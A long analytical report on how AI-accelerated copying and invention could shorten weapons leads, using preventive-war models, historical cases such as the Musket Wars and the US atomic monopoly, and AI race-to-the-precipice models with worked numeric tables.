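People who study AI and science disagree about whether AI will speed science up or slow it down. Pruet and colleagues contrast Microsoft's goal with a quotation from Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who also worked on the study by Kirgis. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that AI could slow science if it makes good predictions from wrong theories, because researchers would keep those theories for longer. Pruet and colleagues think the case for a substantial speed-up is getting stronger, but say that there are very few measurements and no sound way to extrapolate from them. An analyst who sees "ten times faster" in a briefing should therefore ask whether the figure began as a measurement, a goal or a scenario.

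### Finding a secret without stealing it

A follower can also end a lead by making the same discovery independently, without a spy, a leak or a captured weapon. In 1973, Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, worked out a practical form of public-key cryptography, which lets people exchange secret messages without first sharing a secret key. GCHQ kept the method secret, but three researchers at an American university found it independently and published it in 1977.

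Pruet and colleagues use the GCHQ case to distinguish two kinds of secret. Social secrets are facts about people, such as what ministers said about a war plan. Technological secrets are facts about the physical world, including algorithms and ways of applying physics to weapons. Security guards, vetting and isolated networks can't stop a technological secret from being discovered independently, because a clever enough person or AI could in principle work it out without any access to its owner.

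In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic used AI to refute the same conjecture, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, within days of each other. The conjecture concerned 3-SAT, a standard logic problem that asks whether a long list of simple conditions can all be true at once. It held that the time needed to solve the hardest cases grows exponentially with the number of variables, and many results in computer science relied on it. OpenAI released its AI's refutation on 26 October with a computer-checked proof, and researchers posted simpler proofs within days, as the computer scientist Lance Fortnow described in *The Exponential Time Refutation*. Anthropic published its own refutation in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* and said that an internal Claude model had found the central algorithm on 16 October without human input.

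Keeping its refutation secret would have given OpenAI little or no lead over Anthropic, which already had the algorithm ten days before OpenAI's announcement. The simpler proofs also show how quickly people can improve on a published result. These facts suggest that a purely mathematical advantage may now last only weeks between rivals with equally good AI.

This may not apply to weapons in general. The two companies had models of similar ability and had read the same published research, while a rival state might have weaker models and fewer chips. A rumour that the problem had been solved might have encouraged the second company to try it, and knowing that a problem can be solved is a valuable hint. People also notice coincidences like this one but seldom hear about discoveries that only one laboratory has made. Most importantly, a working algorithm is the finished product, while someone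 who rediscovers the principle of a new radar still has to build it.

Another discovery that October concerned the origin of the "seed" numbers behind widely used American standards for elliptic-curve cryptography, a way of securing messages and digital signatures. The National Security Agency (NSA) supplied the seeds without explanation for a standard adopted in 2000, and some people suspected that it had chosen them to create a hidden weakness. An NSA employee had recalled that the seeds came from a joke phrase, so people searched for the phrase. Anthropic reported in *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* that an internal Claude model took under half an hour to find that the seeds had instead come from an ordinary random number generator started from a computer's clock. The cryptographer Filippo Valsorda, who had offered a bounty for the answer three years earlier, reproduced the result.

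How the NSA chose a number is a fact about what people did, so this secret is closer to a social secret than a technological one. Yet the model could find it because the seeds were public, so anyone could test a guess by running the generator and checking whether it produced the same numbers. Whether someone can easily check a guess may therefore matter more than whether the secret is social or technological.

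By that standard, the secrets most at risk are algorithms, codes and methods of processing data, because a follower can test its guesses on a computer. The recipe for a radar-absorbing coating is safer, since testing each guess requires making a sample and measuring it. A private cabinet decision may be safer still. An AI might guess the decision, but a rival could not confirm the guess before the decision took effect.

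Rediscovery also changes how a lead is calculated, because the follower is doing the inventor's work and its own speed of innovation matters as well as b. Suppose a weapon takes five years to copy, and the follower would spend the first two learning how it works. If the follower's AI works this out in six months, the lead falls to 3.5 years. If the follower already knew before the leader fielded the weapon, the lead is three years or less. In either case, the follower saves time only on getting and understanding information.

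### Estimates for three weapons

The following estimates apply the lead formula to drone vision software, an air-to-air missile and a fighter engine. All the inputs are illustrative. The baselines come from past cases where possible, but nobody has measured what share of the work AI can speed up.

Each estimate assumes that AI makes a certain share of the work five times faster and leaves the rest unchanged. It also assumes that both sides have equally good AI, a defensible simplification since the rivals' best public models are only months apart. The estimates leave out countermeasures and rediscovery, either of which could end the lead sooner.

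| | Drone vision software | Air-to-air missile | Fighter engine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying time without AI (M) | 2 years | 5 years | 20 years |
| Time between the leader's generations without AI (G) | 1 year | 10 years | 25 years |
| Share of copying that AI speeds | 70% | 40% | 30% |
| Share of innovation that AI speeds | 60% | 35% | 35% |
| Lead with AI | 0.9 years | 3.4 years | 15.2 years |
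| Time between generations with AI | 0.5 years | 7.2 years | 18 years |
| Generations behind without AI | 2.0 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Generations behind with AI | 1.7 | 0.47 | 0.84 |

**Drone vision software.** Two years is within the range of one to four years for simple weapons, and matches the drone examples above. The yearly generation is a guess for a product whose makers update it often. AI speeds most of the copying because much of that work is reading and writing code with a known goal. The share of innovation that AI speeds is a little lower because inventors also have to test their ideas in the field.

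The lead falls from two years to less than eleven months, and the follower is 1.7 generations behind instead of two. The result depends most on how much of the inventor's work AI can speed up. If AI could speed up 70 percent of it, the follower would stay two generations behind, and at 80 percent it would fall 2.4 generations behind. The lead in years would be the same in each case. The result also depends on how good the follower's AI is. If the follower's model made the work only three times faster while the leader's made it five times faster, the lead would be about 13 months and the follower would again be two generations behind.

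**An air-to-air missile.** The Soviet Union took five years to field its copy of the Sidewinder, which is the top of the range for intermediate weapons. About ten years passed between the first Sidewinder and its next important American version. AI could help with guidance software, design and the analysis of test flights, but engineers would still have to make and fire missiles. The two shares are close because inventing and copying involve much of the same work.

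AI cuts the lead from 5 years to 3.4 but barely changes it when measured in generations. The difference between 0.50 and 0.47 generations is far smaller than the uncertainty in the inputs. The lead depends most on how soon the follower gets a missile to examine. Once Soviet engineers had one, they needed only two or three years to copy it. If the lead without AI were 2.5 years, AI would cut it to 1.7 years, or about a quarter of a generation. Getting an intact missile on the first day would save 2.5 years without AI, compared with 1.6 years from AI alone.

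China took roughly 20 years to field a fighter engine in the class of the F-22's, if the reports about the WS-15 are right. The figure of 25 years between generations is a guess. For this engine, AI speeds a larger share of innovation than of copying. A leader that already has skilled workers and suitable factories can spend more of its time on design and simulation, where AI helps, while a newcomer has to spend more of its time learning to make the parts.

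With AI, the lead falls by almost five years, to 15.2 years, but the follower ends up slightly further behind when the lead is measured in generations. The follower's starting point matters most. China now has experience it lacked when it began the WS-15. If it would need only ten years to copy the next American engine without AI, the lead with AI would be 7.6 years, or 0.42 generations. For a newcomer starting from the 20-year baseline, the lead would still be 14 years even if AI did its 30 percent of the copying instantly.

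## Whether a shorter lead makes war more likely

If AI cuts a weapons lead from ten years to six, the rival catches up sooner and the leader has less time to use its advantage. Scholars disagree about whether this makes war more or less likely.

Balance-of-power theory supports the first answer. On this view, a state is less likely to attack an opponent of about equal strength, because it can't count on winning. Kenneth Waltz, the American political scientist most closely linked with the theory, applied it to nuclear weapons in 1981. He argued that their spread would make governments more cautious, since even a weak state with nuclear weapons could devastate an attacker. But he preferred gradual spread to either rapid spread or no spread.

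Preventive-war theory suggests that a shorter lead makes war more likely. A preventive war is one that a state starts to stop a rival from growing stronger later. A leading state has a window of opportunity in which it can still exploit its advantage by threat or force. If rivals can copy its weapons faster, that window closes sooner, and the leader may decide to fight while it still expects to win. Scholars including A. J. P. Taylor, Jack Levy and Dale Copeland have explained past wars in this way.

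Both theories can be right because they describe different periods. Equality may keep the peace once the rival has the weapon, even if the prospect of equality leads to war beforehand. Faster copying therefore brings the safer period sooner but can make the wait for it more dangerous.

### The commitment problem

The political scientists James Fearon and Robert Powell explained why a leader in this position might fight instead of negotiating. War destroys lives and wealth, so there should be some peaceful settlement that both sides prefer. But a rival that is about to grow stronger can't credibly promise to keep to the settlement afterwards, which is known as a commitment problem. Fearon stressed that the leader may fight even if it doesn't fear an attack, because it fears the peace terms it would later have to accept.

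Suppose two states dispute the income from an oilfield. Only the leader has a new weapon, and it would win a war nine times out of ten. Once the rival has copied the weapon, the leader would win five times out of ten. War would cost each side a tenth of the income every year from then on. If the leader fights now, it can expect 80 percent of the income, which is 90 percent minus the cost of war. If it waits until the rival has the weapon, the rival can expect 40 percent from fighting and won't let the leader keep more than 60 percent.

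To put off a war, the rival could at most give the leader all of the income until the rival has the weapon. The leader does better to take the money if it expects the rival to need thirty years, but to fight if it expects the rival to need only three.

### Bas and Coe's model

In earlier models by Fearon and Powell, both sides knew in advance when power would shift. Bas and Coe built a model in which they know only the odds. State A has the weapon and state B doesn't. The two states take turns, one per period, to propose a new division of the disputed benefits, and B goes first. The state that receives the offer can accept it, refuse it and keep the existing division, or attack. If there is no war, B may get the weapon before the next period. The model uses these symbols:

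- p10 is A's chance of winning a war while only A has the weapon.
- p11 is A's chance of winning once both have it.
- cA and cB are the costs of war to A and B in every later period, as shares of the disputed benefits.
- λ is the chance that B gets the weapon in any one period.
- δ is the value of next period's benefits relative to this period's, so 0.95 means that both sides value them 5 percent less.

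War follows if:

p10 − cA + [δ/(1−δ)] × λ × (p10 − p11) > 1 + [δ/(1−δ)] × λ × (cA + cB)

The formula compares A's two choices. If A fights now, it can expect p10 − cA in every period. If it waits, it gets at most all the benefits (the 1 on the right) until B has the weapon, and p11 + cB after that. The term δ/(1−δ) is today's value of one unit of benefit in every future period, which is 19 when δ is 0.95.

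In the oilfield example, p10 is 0.9, p11 is 0.5 and both costs are 0.1. The condition becomes 0.8 + 7.6λ > 1 + 3.8λ, so war follows if λ exceeds about 0.053. If a period is a year, the average wait for B's copy is 1/λ years, so war follows if A expects its lead to last less than about 19 years. If p10 is only 0.7, the condition becomes 0.6 + 3.8λ > 1 + 3.8λ, which is never true. The next table keeps p11 and δ fixed and shows how much the result depends on the other inputs.

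| p10 | Cost of war to each side | War follows if λ exceeds | War follows if the average lead is under |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.026 | 38 years |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.053 | 19 years |
| 0.9 | 0.15 | 0.132 | 7.6 years |
| 0.8 | 0.10 | 0.158 | 6.3 years |
| 0.9 | 0.20 | Never | Never |
| 0.7 | 0.10 | Never | Never |

The speed of copying matters only if the copied weapon would shift the odds of victory by more than both sides' combined losses from the war, measured as a share of the value of what they are fighting over. Most of the weapons described above would not shift the odds that much in a dispute between major powers. A fibre-optic drone can decide a local battle, but it doesn't raise its owner's chance of winning a war from 50% to 90%.

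When the shift is large enough, a shorter lead always strengthens the case for war in this model. In the fourth row, the ten-year lead from the first worked example (without AI) is safe, the 6.4-year lead (with an equal speed-up) is only just safe, and the 3.3-year lead (with a larger gain for copying) results in war. But the thresholds can't serve as forecasts, because changing p10 from 0.9 to 0.8 moves the threshold from 19 years to about 6, and no government can estimate its chance of victory that precisely.

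The model also contains the balance-of-power argument. Once both states have the weapon, they don't go to war, because both prefer a settlement that gives A a share between p11 − cA and p11 + cB. (One formula in the manuscript has p10 where it should have p11.) This result assumes that both sides know the true odds, and two equal states could still fight if each expected to win.

Bas and Coe also assume that neither side can reliably check whether the other is keeping an agreement not to build the weapon, and that A can't make up for B's copy by buying more of the arms A already has. A shorter lead would be less dangerous if either assumption were false.

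### Time to attack and time to rebuild

In a footnote, Bas and Coe explain that they let B make the first offer so that A can attack before B has any chance of getting the weapon. Real leaders have to move troops, build up stocks and persuade allies while the rival keeps working on the weapon.

To include this delay in the model, suppose A needs two years to prepare, then attacks only if B still lacks the weapon. The chance that B gets it in those two years is 1 − (1 − λ)², which is 19 percent if λ is 0.1 and 84 percent if λ is 0.6. The table uses the oilfield numbers to show how much A gains by attacking instead of letting B get the weapon. The gains are in years' worth of the disputed income and leave out the cost of the preparations.

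| λ | Average lead | Chance that B gets the weapon within two years | Gain from attacking at once | Gain from attacking after two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 years | 19% | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| 0.2 | 5 years | 36% | 2.3 | 1.3 |
| 0.4 | 2.5 years | 64% | 3.1 | 1.0 |
| 0.6 | 1.7 years | 84% | 3.4 | 0.5 |
| 0.8 | 1.25 years | 96% | 3.5 | 0.1 |

If A can attack at once, its gain rises steadily as copying gets faster. If A needs two years to prepare, the gain peaks at a lead of about five years and falls as the lead gets shorter, because the lead will probably end before A is ready. If preparing cost 0.6 years' worth of income, A would prepare for war when it expected a lead of ten, five or two and a half years, but not when it expected 1.7 years. Very fast copying can therefore be safer than moderately fast copying.

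The most dangerous length of lead depends on how long the leading state needs to prepare an attack. A state that keeps large forces ready near its rival might need only weeks, and an air strike on a single factory takes less preparation than an invasion. Bas and Coe note that a limited strike might be cheaper than a full war but might have to be repeated.

A strike also achieves less if the rival can rebuild quickly. *Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro 2014) models preventive attacks on states that are trying to arm. In one version of the model, an attack delays the rival's programme for a fixed number of years instead of ending it. Suppose the weapon would raise the rival's share of the benefits by 0.4, and the two sides together would lose the equivalent of two years' benefits in the attack. With a discount factor (δ) of 0.95, the formula implies that the leader should attack only if this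 sets the rival back by at least five years. If AI helped the rival to rebuild in two years, the attack would no longer be worthwhile.

### When the rival's gain won't last

Bas and Coe conclude that war is more likely when the shift in power is durable as well as large and likely. A leading state that expects to field a better weapon soon has less to fear from a copy of its present one. In the oilfield example, suppose A expects B to match its power for only two years. A would lose at most 0.4 of the income in each year, or 0.8 of a year's income in total. War would cost A 0.1 of the income every year from now on, which is worth 2 years' income today, so A would rather accept two years of equality than fight.

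That calculation assumes that B doesn't use its two good years to attack. In an appendix, Bas and Coe let the balance of power change repeatedly, and find that peace survives over a narrower range of balances when changes are more frequent. A decisive war settles the outcome permanently, so the side that is temporarily ahead has a reason to fight before it loses its advantage.

This matters when AI speeds invention and copying equally. In the first worked example, the leader then brought out a new generation every 9.6 years instead of every 15, which would create about ten new leads in a century instead of about seven. If each had a 5 percent chance of leading to war, the chance of at least one war in the century would rise from 29 to 41 percent. The chance per lead might fall as leads get shorter, but it would have to fall by about a third to offset the greater number of leads.

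### Before either side has the weapon

A war can also begin before either state has the weapon. Let λA and λB be each state's chance of getting it in the next period, p00 A's chance of victory while neither has it, and p01 A's chance if only B has it. The expected shift in A's chance of victory is:

Δp = λA(1 − λB)(p10 − p00) + (1 − λA)λB(p01 − p00) + λAλB(p11 − p00)

Suppose p00 and p11 are 0.5, p10 is 0.9 and p01 is 0.1. If both states have a 20 percent chance of getting the weapon each year, the possible gains and losses cancel out, so Δp is zero and neither attacks yet. If A's chance is 5 percent and B's is 25 percent, Δp is −0.08. Over the long run, that loss equals about one and a half years of the disputed benefits. With war costs of 0.1 each, A attacks if it also expects that whichever state gets the weapon first will attack the other. Levy had long argued that fear of a later war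 could cause an earlier one, and Bas and Coe's model shows how this can be rational.

Rivals that advance at the same speed are therefore less likely to fight at this stage. If they advance very fast, one may never have the weapon alone for long. If each state has a 20 percent chance of getting the weapon in a given year, both get it together in only 11 percent of the years in which either does. If each has a 90 percent chance, the figure is 82 percent. AI may produce such near-ties in software and algorithms, as when OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the same conjecture within days of each other.

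Uncertainty about the next invention should also discourage war. Bas and Coe point out that few new technologies greatly change the balance of power, so a government that doesn't know what the next one will be has little reason to fight over it. War is more likely when both sides have seen the weapon used elsewhere and know which of them will get it first.

Bas and Coe illustrate this with the Six-Day War of 1967. Israel was much closer to a nuclear bomb than Egypt, which gave Egypt a motive to attack first. Some historians think that Israel struck partly because it took Egyptian troop movements for the start of an attack on its nuclear programme. Bas and Coe acknowledge that other historians dispute this, so the case illustrates how the mechanism could work but is weaker evidence that it caused the war.

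### The Musket Wars

In the early nineteenth century, European traders and whalers began to visit the northern coast of New Zealand more often. Northern tribes of the Māori, the country's indigenous people, bought muskets from them and began to raid southern tribes that had none. The resulting Musket Wars lasted almost thirty years and, by some estimates, reduced the Māori population by more than a quarter. Earlier fighting had usually been local and limited to short summer campaigns that killed far fewer people.

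Bas and Coe argue that the northern tribes attacked because they knew their advantage was temporary. The ships would soon find other places to trade, and nobody could stop them, so λ was high. The attackers could also fight with little risk or hardship. They could shoot from a distance, and potatoes, another European import, fed them on long expeditions.

The pattern fits the theory, but it also fits a simpler explanation, that the northern tribes attacked because they could win. Old quarrels and the duty to avenge past defeats also motivated many of the raids. A tribe that attacked earlier when it expected its enemy to get muskets soon would be better evidence for the preventive motive, but Bas and Coe don't present such a case.

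The end of the wars gives some support to balance-of-power theory. By the late 1830s most tribes had muskets, and large-scale fighting died down. But exhaustion and the spread of Christianity may also explain the decline.

### Why the United States didn't attack before 1949

President Harry Truman never ordered a preventive attack on the Soviet Union during the American atomic monopoly, although conditions seemed ideal for one. The United States alone had an enormously powerful weapon, and everyone knew that its main rival was trying to copy it. In June 1946 Truman wrote himself a note about getting plenty of atomic bombs and using them to "drop one on Stalin". Senior officials also seriously considered a preventive attack.

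Many historians give military reasons for this. The United States had sent most of its soldiers home, had few bombs, and didn't know enough about Soviet nuclear sites to target them precisely, while the Soviet army could have retaliated in Western Europe. Others emphasise morality, arguing that the American public would not have accepted an unprovoked attack that killed millions of civilians.

Bas and Coe add a third explanation, that Washington thought it had time. American intelligence saw only a small chance of a Soviet test before 1953, so Bas and Coe consider a version of the model in which λ rises each year. With the oilfield numbers, a leader that can attack now does better to wait another year if the rival's chance of success in that year is below about 5 percent, however high that chance becomes later. Waiting puts off the costs of war, and the leader will probably still be able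 to attack afterwards. If Washington put the chance of a Soviet test in 1949 at, say, 1 percent, it had reason to wait, even if it was willing to fight in 1952.

In that version of the model, the follower can get lucky and succeed before the leader acts, and it has a reason to hide its progress. A leader that could watch every step might wait until the last moment and then attack, but one that sees nothing has to spread its estimate of when the follower will succeed over many years, and may never find any single year alarming enough to attack. The Soviet Union concealed its programme carefully and delayed its first test until it had enough material for further bombs, since one tested bomb would have been little protection.

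The argument about cost depends on this third explanation. The United States wasn't ready for war in 1948, but the large military build-up it began in 1950 took only two years, and it could have done the same from 1946 to 1948. A government that expected to keep its monopoly until 1953 had little reason to pay for that so early. But Gordin gives more weight to the lack of troops, aircraft and bombs, and Bas and Coe accept that their model can't show which explanation is right.

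The case suggests that faster copying is more likely to cause a preventive war if the leading country expects it. If American analysts in 1946 had correctly predicted a test in 1949, the hawks in Washington would have had a stronger argument for attacking first. An analyst who warns today that AI has halved the time a rival needs to copy a weapon may make an attack more likely, even if the warning is correct.

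Events after the Soviet test only partly support balance-of-power theory. The two superpowers never fought a full-scale war with each other, but the Soviet Union grew bolder once it had the bomb, and in 1950 it approved North Korea's invasion of the South.

### Hidden programmes and mistaken wars

Leaders usually have to guess how far a rival's weapons programme has advanced, and sometimes whether it exists at all. Debs and Monteiro show that this uncertainty can cause wars even when the rival has no programme.

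In their model, there is no war if the leader can always see whether the rival has a weapons programme. The rival knows that the leader would attack any programme worth attacking, so it doesn't start one. If the leader might miss the programme, the rival may try to build the weapon in secret and present it as an accomplished fact. The leader knows this, and so may attack without clear evidence that a programme exists.

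The result depends on four quantities: the chance ps that the leader detects a programme, the rival's gain G from the weapon, the cost k of the programme, and the total cost of a war to both sides. Debs and Monteiro show that the rival does not start a programme if (1 − ps) × G ≤ k. In the next table, G is 0.3 and the total cost of a war is 0.2, measured in units of one period's benefits.

| Chance of detection | Cost of the programme | Chance of war | Share of wars against an innocent rival |
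|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.05 | 80% | 17% |
| 80% | 0.05 | 77% | 2% |
| 85% | 0.05 | 0 | None |
| 85% | 0.02 | 91% | 4% |

The chances of war are unrealistically high, partly because war does little damage in the example and partly because each state makes only one decision. The change between the last two rows is more informative. When the programme costs 0.05, detecting 85 percent of programmes is enough to deter the rival. If AI cuts the cost to 0.02, the leader would need to detect at least 93 percent to keep the peace.

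AI could also make weapons programmes harder to detect. The Soviet bomb needed mines, reactors and hundreds of thousands of workers, but a team writing better guidance software with AI needs the kind of computers that ordinary companies use. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a RAND collection, that military and civilian uses of AI are often so alike that inspectors would have to pry into a state's military and economic secrets to tell them apart.

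*A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (Bas and Coe, 2016) models a leader that knows its rival has a programme but sees its progress only occasionally. The leader waits until the rival seems close to success, then attacks. The outcome depends largely on chance. The rival may succeed unexpectedly early, or a report may reveal its progress and trigger an attack. If no report arrives, the leader grows more suspicious and may attack a programme that has hardly advanced.

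A leader that hears nothing about a rival's weapons programme can grow more alarmed as time passes. Suppose the programme has two stages, and the rival has a 30 percent chance of completing the first in any year and then a 10 percent chance of completing the second. If the leader hears nothing and the rival hasn't produced a weapon, the leader should put the chance that the rival has reached the second stage at 28 percent after one year and 77 percent after five. If AI doubles the chance of completing the first stage to 60 percent, the estimate passes 80 percent after two years. The leader then has less time to find out how far the rival has got before it feels it must act.

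Bas and Coe therefore conclude that slowing a rival's programme may make the rival more likely to get the weapon, because the leader becomes more patient and the rival may finish while it waits. By the same reasoning, faster copying may not help the rival if the leader responds by attacking earlier. Better monitoring can also help the rival in their model, whereas Debs and Monteiro find that it makes war less likely. The two findings are compatible, because a leader that trusts its intelligence may avoid a war by waiting and still be too late to stop the weapon.

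The American-led invasion of Iraq in 2003 shows that such a mistake can help cause a war. Fear of Iraqi nuclear, chemical and biological weapons was one of the main reasons for the invasion, but inspectors later found that Iraq had no active nuclear weapons programme.

A leading state that is unsure of a rival's intentions has options short of war. *Hedging for Better Bets* describes a model in which a declining leader contains its rival in limited ways. This reduces what the rival gains by faking friendliness, so its cooperation becomes better evidence that it means no harm. In that model, preventive war happens only when the leader knows that the rival's aims conflict with its own. But the leader needs time to observe the rival's behavior, and faster copying of weapons would shorten that time.

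### Nuclear weapons and beliefs about AI

In the examples so far, war does little enough damage that victory is worth having, which is doubtful between nuclear-armed states. If the leader permanently lost half of the disputed benefits to nuclear retaliation, even a fall in its chance of winning from 0.9 to 0.5 would be too small to justify war, and the speed of copying would make no difference.

In his chapter of the RAND collection, Fearon argues that very advanced AI is unlikely to remove this protection, though some writers think it could do so by finding a rival's nuclear forces or shooting down its missiles. A disarming first strike would require an enormous number of things to go right at once, and nobody could test the operation beforehand. The defender could use decoys, move its forces at random and cut its command systems off from outside networks. Even a country with an excellent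 missile shield would have to worry about small nuclear devices that an enemy had already smuggled in. Fearon concludes that getting advanced AI first wouldn't give a state a military advantage that could justify a preventive attack.

Even if Fearon is right, a government might believe otherwise. Karl Mueller argues in the same collection that stability depends on what decision-makers expect AI to do, regardless of what it can do. In another chapter, Sarah Kreps thinks the greatest danger is a long period when nobody knows how far a rival has got, and that a faster, more open race could be safer. Miles Brundage replies, in effect, that speed itself is the danger, because competitors cut corners on safety and security. On preventive war, Kreps's argument fits the models better, but only if the race is open, because a fast and secret race would leave the leader short of time and badly informed.

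Burdette and Demelash apply preventive-war theory to AI in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. According to RAND's summary of their paper, uncertainty about advanced AI could make the pressure to attack especially strong, but it could also discourage leaders from taking a great risk to prevent a distant and unclear danger. Clark (2025) notes in *Import AI 430* that if leaders who believe in powerful AI are more likely to attack, then explaining its importance to them may raise the risk of war.

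### When faster copying stabilises and when it doesn't

People disagree about how often leaders start preventive wars. *Historical Trends on Preemption*, a paper in the US Defense Department's reading room, notes that many political scientists consider such wars rare, and argues that people have forgotten important examples. None of the followers in the weapons cases above, from the Soviet Union with its B-29 copy to China with its J-20, suffered a preventive attack because of the copy. An analyst should therefore start from a low probability of preventive war and raise it only for a specific reason.

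For most weapons, faster copying probably reduces the risk of war slightly or leaves it unchanged. Better drone software or a longer-range missile isn't worth a war between major powers, so a shorter lead mainly gives its holder less time to bully others. The effect can be different once a war has begun, because a side that is already fighting has less to lose by attacking. If it expects its advantage to disappear within a year, it has a reason to launch its offensive now.

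The risk is greatest when the weapon could decide a war and the states can't destroy each other with nuclear weapons. Even then, the risk depends on how far the lead falls. Suppose the leader needs two years to prepare an attack. With the oilfield numbers, cutting an average lead from twelve years to five roughly doubles the leader's gain from attacking, from 0.7 to 1.3 years' worth of income. Cutting the lead to fifteen months reduces the gain to 0.1. If AI keeps speeding up copying, a rivalry could become more dangerous before it becomes safer.

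Faster copying is also safer if it helps both sides equally, because neither then expects to fall behind. A leader that expects only its rival to speed up has a reason to fight. Accurate intelligence reduces the risk of war when it shows that a rival has no programme or is years from success, but it can trigger an attack when it shows that the rival is months away and the leader is ready to strike.

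## How faster copying changes racing, secrecy and sabotage

A leading state rarely attacks a rival for copying its weapons. It is more likely to change how much it spends on new weapons, how carefully it develops them and how much it hides. It may also try to sabotage the rival's work.

### The incentive to invent

Economists use the word "spillovers" for the benefits of research that go to people who didn't pay for it. A company that invents a better battery bears the whole cost, but imitators and customers share the gain, so companies tend to do less research than would be best for society. Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen estimated in 2013 that research by American firms was worth at least twice as much to society as to the firms themselves. Governments try to correct the shortfall in research with patents and subsidies.

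A new weapon, like a new product, is worth less to its inventor if a rival will soon copy it. But no court will enforce a patent against a rival state, and a copied weapon makes its inventor less safe, whereas imitation in a market benefits customers. A state also has to consider that if it doesn't develop the weapon, its rival might.

Suppose a state would gain $2 billion a year from having a new weapon before its rival, and would lose $3 billion a year if the rival had it first. If the state holds back, there is a 50 percent chance that the rival will invent the weapon. Inventing it first is then worth 2 + 0.5 × 3, or $3.5 billion, for each year that a lead would last. A ten-year lead justifies spending up to $35 billion, but if faster copying cuts the lead to 3.3 years, it justifies only about $12 billion. A weapon that costs $15 billion to develop then becomes a bad investment. Fear of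 the rival doesn't change this, because the rival's lead would be just as short.

AI may also make invention cheaper. If the cost fell by a factor of 1.56, the same as the speed-up in the first worked example, the weapon would cost $9.6 billion and be worth developing again. A state could also shift spending from weapons that are easy to copy, such as drone software, to those that are hard to copy, such as jet engines.

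The United States has the most to lose from spillovers to rivals. Pruet and colleagues report that in 2016 it spent $78.1 billion on defence research and development, over seven times as much as all the other members of the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries. But a follower can't save all that money by copying. The economists Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal argued in 1989 that firms do research partly so they can understand other firms' discoveries, and the Stasi results suggest the same is true of countries.

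A leader can respond to fast copying by moving on to the next weapon sooner, but a better weapon reduces the value of the weapons a state already has. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) credits this point to the political scientist Samuel Huntington. When Britain launched HMS Dreadnought, it lost the most because it had the world's largest fleet of older battleships. The faster a rival can copy the new weapon, the less time the leader has to make up for that loss.

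Alternatively, the leader can hide the weapon until it is needed. The US Air Force had the F-117 ready for operations in 1983 but didn't admit it existed until 1988. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance each year of a crisis in which a weapon would matter, and a rival needs three years to copy the weapon after learning of it. If the leader fields the weapon openly, the chance that a crisis will come before the rival has copied it is 27 percent. If the leader hides it, and the rival has a 10 percent chance each year of finding out anyway, that chance is 65 percent. When copying takes ten years, hiding the weapon raises the chance only from 65 to 83 percent. Faster copying therefore makes secrecy more attractive, although a hidden weapon can't deter anyone.

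Companies may become more secretive too. Pat Fitch, a deputy director at Los Alamos, told Pruet and colleagues that AI could weaken the case for patents, in which an inventor publishes a design in return for years of exclusive use. If AI can quickly find a way around the patent, a trade secret may be worth more. Fewer published designs would slow a follower that relies on open sources.

### When close rivals take more risks

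Some technologies are dangerous to develop, so a state that hurries may cause an accident that harms everyone. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, model a race to build a very powerful AI, in which a team can get ahead by skimping on safety. The model uses these quantities:

- c is a team's capability, drawn at random between 0 and μ. A high μ means that skill matters much more than cutting corners.
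- s is the level of safety the team chooses, from 0 to 1.
- e is enmity, from 0 if a team doesn't mind who wins to 1 if a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster.

The team with the highest c − s wins. Its project succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Each team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − e and a disaster at 0.

If the teams know each other's capabilities, the result depends on Δ, the gap in capability between the best two. To draw level with a leader whose safety is s, the second team would have to cut its own safety to s − Δ. Winning would then be worth s − Δ to it, while letting the leader win would be worth (1 − e)s, where e is the enmity between the teams. These are equal when s = Δ/e, so the leader chooses that level of safety, or full safety if Δ is larger than e. The leader therefore takes more risk when its rival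 is closer behind. With an enmity of 0.8, the chance of disaster is 50 percent at a gap of 0.4 and 75 percent at a gap of 0.2.

Copying can raise or lower the risk in this race, depending on when it happens. Stealing the leader's work before the race ends narrows the gap. In the last example, a theft that cut the gap from 0.4 to 0.2 would raise the chance of disaster from 50 to 75 percent. But if the loser expects to copy the winner's technology soon afterwards, losing matters less, which lowers e. If e fell from 0.8 to 0.4 and the gap stayed at 0.4, the leader could adopt full safety. If copying halved both e and the gap, the risk would stay at 50 percent. An analyst should therefore ask whether AI helps a rival more during development or after the weapon appears.

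*Safety Not Guaranteed*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, finds that in its model, a follower that is only moderately hostile to the leader uses a risky technology only if it catches up. Faster copying would make such a follower more likely to catch up, and so more likely to use the technology before making it safe.

The models differ on whether fear of a worse disaster would make states more careful. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), this fear has no effect on the decision to deploy a very advanced AI, because a state that waits can't stop its rival from causing the disaster. In a nuclear standoff, by contrast, a state that doesn't strike first also avoids retaliation. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that states choose more safety on average when a disaster would harm them more. The results probably differ because states in the first model can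 only deploy or wait, which gives them no way to reduce the danger, while states in the second can choose more safety.

Supporters of racing often describe it as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes this, arguing that these supporters may overestimate the benefits of winning and that one state's decision to race makes its opponent more likely to race. Fast copying strengthens the first objection, because the winner gains less if its technology soon spreads.

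These models fit pathogens and very powerful AI better than ordinary weapons. A faulty jet engine may kill a test pilot, but it won't harm the rival state. Emery-Xu and colleagues accept that states developing a new fighter or tank are unlikely to cut many corners on safety, even against a bitter rival, because losing such a race does them little harm.

### When knowing a rival's progress helps

The next table shows the chance of disaster in a race between two teams, calculated with the formulas from Armstrong and colleagues. Each team may know neither team's capability, only its own, or both.

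| Enmity (e) | Importance of skill (μ) | Neither known | Only its own known | Both known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
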